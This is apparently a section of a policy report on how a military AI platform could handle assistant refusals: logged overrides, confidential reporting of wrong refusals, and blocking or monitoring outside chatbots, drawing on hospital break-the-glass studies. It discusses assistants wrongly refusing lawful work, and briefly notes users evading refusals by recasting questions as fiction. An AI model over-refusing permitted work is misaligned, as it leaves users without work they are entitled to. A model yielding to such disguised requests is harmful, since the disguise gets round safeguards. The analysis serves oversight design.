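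### A logged override

An override lets the user decide that a refusal is wrong, provided someone can check the decision later. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. A doctor without permission to open a patient's record sees a warning, enters a reason and gets in, and the computer logs the access.

On GenAI.mil, the artillery officer could press a button after a refusal, choose a task and explain the request in a sentence. The platform would warn that a reviewer might read the exchange, then supply the answer. It would store the explanation with the refusal, the answer and the model version. An investigator would then find the officer's real purpose in the log instead of the false one a jailbreak would have left.

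The platform could bypass a runtime filter for a single request, but it could not switch off safety tuning. When a refusal comes from safety tuning, the platform would have to send the request to a second approved model that refuses less, and someone would have to test that model and maintain its configuration baseline. Some requests, such as help with stealing classified data, should have no override.

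*A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, 2010) describes how doctors at a Portuguese hospital responded to an access restriction they could override. Only 11 doctors had standing permission to read reports containing genetic information. Over 15 weeks in 2009, other doctors tried to open such reports 385 times. They overrode the restriction ("broke the glass") 208 times (54 percent) and turned back 177 times (46 percent). The hospital emailed a summary to their superiors every week.

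The warning evidently stopped some unnecessary access, though some of the doctors who turned back may have mistaken the message for a fault. The comparison with the previous year is less convincing. Unauthorised openings fell from about 17 to about 6 per 100 genetic reports, but the number of reports had tripled, and doctors may seldom open old ones. The total number of openings rose slightly, from roughly 190 to 208.

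Staff at other hospitals used overrides so routinely that having the restriction was little different from having none. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital that used overrides extensively and concluded that the overrides were too frequent to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.

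The number of overrides can be misleading on its own, however. Australia's national health record system has an emergency override for records that patients have restricted. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found that monthly use rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, while the system was expanding to cover most of the population. Overrides were still only about 0.1 percent of all access. But the patient had set a restriction in just 8.2 percent of cases, so most users either misunderstood the function or pressed it by habit.

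Review of overrides was even weaker. The agency that ran the Australian system asked for a written explanation of every override, but some organisations never replied. Some of the replies it did receive suggested that staff might have broken the law, but the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator later surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had used the override in 2022. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, 65 percent of respondents were apparently unaware that anyone in their organisation had used it, and fewer than 13 percent reviewed their access logs. Written policy made a limited difference, as almost half of the 89 organisations with a policy of recording each override kept no such records.

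A military platform could review every override if refusals were rare. Suppose users send 30 million prompts in six months, the assistants refuse one in 1,000, and users override 54 percent of refusals, as in Portugal. Reviewing the resulting 16,200 overrides at three minutes each would take 810 hours, or about one person's full-time work over the six months. If the assistants refused one prompt in 100, the review would need more than eight people. Reducing wrongful refusals first would make the override easier to supervise.

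Useful reasons for overrides matter as much as the number of reviewers. Rostad and Edsberg found that checking for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and contained vague or ready-made reasons. But the informative reasons showed which needs the hospital should meet without an override. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of hospital medicine cabinets, describes a proposal to ask nurses for the medical reason behind each override so that administrators can fix the cause. If 300 officers gave "troop safety distance" as their reason in one month, the maintainers would know which filter to correct.

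Warning people soon after a violation may also discourage misuse. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 hospital employees who had looked at patient records without permission. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. Four of those who got the email (2 percent) did it again, compared with 90 of those who didn't (40 percent).

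The effect on soldiers would probably be smaller. The hospital employees didn't need the records for their work and could easily stop looking at them, but an officer who has to finish a plan still needs the answer. The result supports sending quick warnings only to people who use an override improperly.

Overrides also add work for people with reasonable requests. The AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises hospitals against putting a break-the-glass step on every employee's own medical record and suggests it only for employees who ask. On a military platform, an override would similarly suit the few subjects where a wrong answer to the wrong person could do serious damage. Requiring one for every question that mentions a weapon would teach users to click through the warning.

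The Portuguese case also suggests that setting policy would take longer than changing the software. The hospital took four years and four months to put the genetic privacy law into practice. Deciding on the rules took two years and five months of that, while the software needed only a few changes.

### A quick channel for reporting wrong refusals

Unlike an override, which helps one user at a time, a report can lead to a correction for everyone. But the artillery officer has only an hour left, so a help desk with no deadline for replies isn't enough. A useful service would have someone on duty who could supply the figure from the manual or point to another approved model, then report the refusal to the maintainers.

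Vendors let customers report suspected wrong blocks in security work. Anthropic (2026) told a customer in September that people with approved access could submit a form and that its staff would review the case. The company would still block ransomware development, whatever the customer's status. Military users often could not send such a form because the prompt might contain sensitive details. The department would need its own staff to receive reports and remove the unit, place and date before forwarding them.

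Even a low reporting rate can reveal a common fault. Suppose each refused user has a 5 percent chance of reporting the refusal, and users decide independently. A filter that wrongly blocks 60 users' artillery questions then has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one report. If it blocks only five, the chance is about 23 percent. Reports are still a poor way to count refusals, because most users don't file one.

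People will report less if they expect punishment, and the most informative reports are the riskiest to make. An officer can report that the assistant refused a plain question without admitting any wrongdoing, but adding that it answered after they rephrased the question as a story means admitting to misleading the system.

Aviation addresses this problem through confidential reporting. NASA collects safety reports from pilots and others for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and removes identifying details before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though the regulator may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

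Separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes would suit the armed forces, where the commander who set the deadline might otherwise read the complaint. A reporting office outside the user's chain of command could keep the user's name confidential and still tell maintainers what went wrong.

The rule on accidental violations fits less well. People who disguise an artillery question as research for a novel do so deliberately, so copying the aviation rule directly would exclude the reports that maintainers most need. The department could extend protection to someone who promptly reports a disguised request, provided the task was lawful and no sensitive data left approved systems. Critics could reasonably object that this rewards people for breaking a rule and then reporting it. Setting a time limit and ending the protection for each kind of refusal once maintainers have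 fixed it would both reduce that incentive.

Protecting users who report faults will achieve little if nobody acts on the reports. Anthropic improved its biology filter within weeks, but a military platform's change control would probably take longer. Maintainers could shorten the wait by testing a few alternative filter settings in advance, so that a board only has to choose one. Otherwise, users who report a fault and run into it again a month later will probably stop reporting.

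### Blocking, monitoring and training

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency recommended these measures in its June 2026 bulletin on shadow AI. They address switching directly, whatever its cause, but do not change the approved assistant's refusals.

Civilian data suggest that many people use outside AI openly on work computers, where an employer can block it. According to the National Law Review, Verizon reported that 67 percent of users accessed AI services on company devices through non-company accounts. Source code was the type of data they submitted most often. The figures come from businesses, many of which have looser rules than the Defense Department, but blocking would probably stop much of the casual use there.

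Personnel blocked from using public chatbots on government computers may continue on their phones. Suppose they make 1,000 visits a month from those computers. After a block, 700 visits stop and 300 move to phones. The number of possible disclosures has fallen by 70 percent, but the department's monitoring now shows none. The department can no longer warn those users or find out what they sent, and officials may conclude that the problem is over.

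No known study measures how often people work around a block. The department could get some evidence by comparing use of GenAI.mil, the approved tool, before and after a block. If GenAI.mil use rose by about as much as use of the blocked tool fell, most people probably switched to GenAI.mil. An anonymous survey could ask whether people used AI on their phones instead.

Monitoring without blocking avoids some of this loss. A same-day warning like the one in the hospital trial could name the approved tool for the task and include a question about whether a refusal had prompted the visit. The answers would provide the missing evidence on why people switch. But some data will already have left by the time the warning arrives, so this approach suits low-risk text better than operational plans. It would also be a poor choice for services such as DeepSeek's public chatbot.

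Training can help with refusals by teaching people to add true context to a refused request, and with switching by teaching them to recognise an unevaluated AI button in approved software. The effect may be modest, since many organisations in the Australian survey did not follow their own written rules. Training also cannot make a slow tool faster or correct a faulty filter.

For people who switch because another product is more capable, improving the approved one is more promising. The official with a home Claude account wanted agents and an email connection, and adding them would remove a reason to leave the platform. It would also give the assistant access to more sensitive data and add components that need testing, so the department would accept a new risk on its own network to reduce one on home computers.
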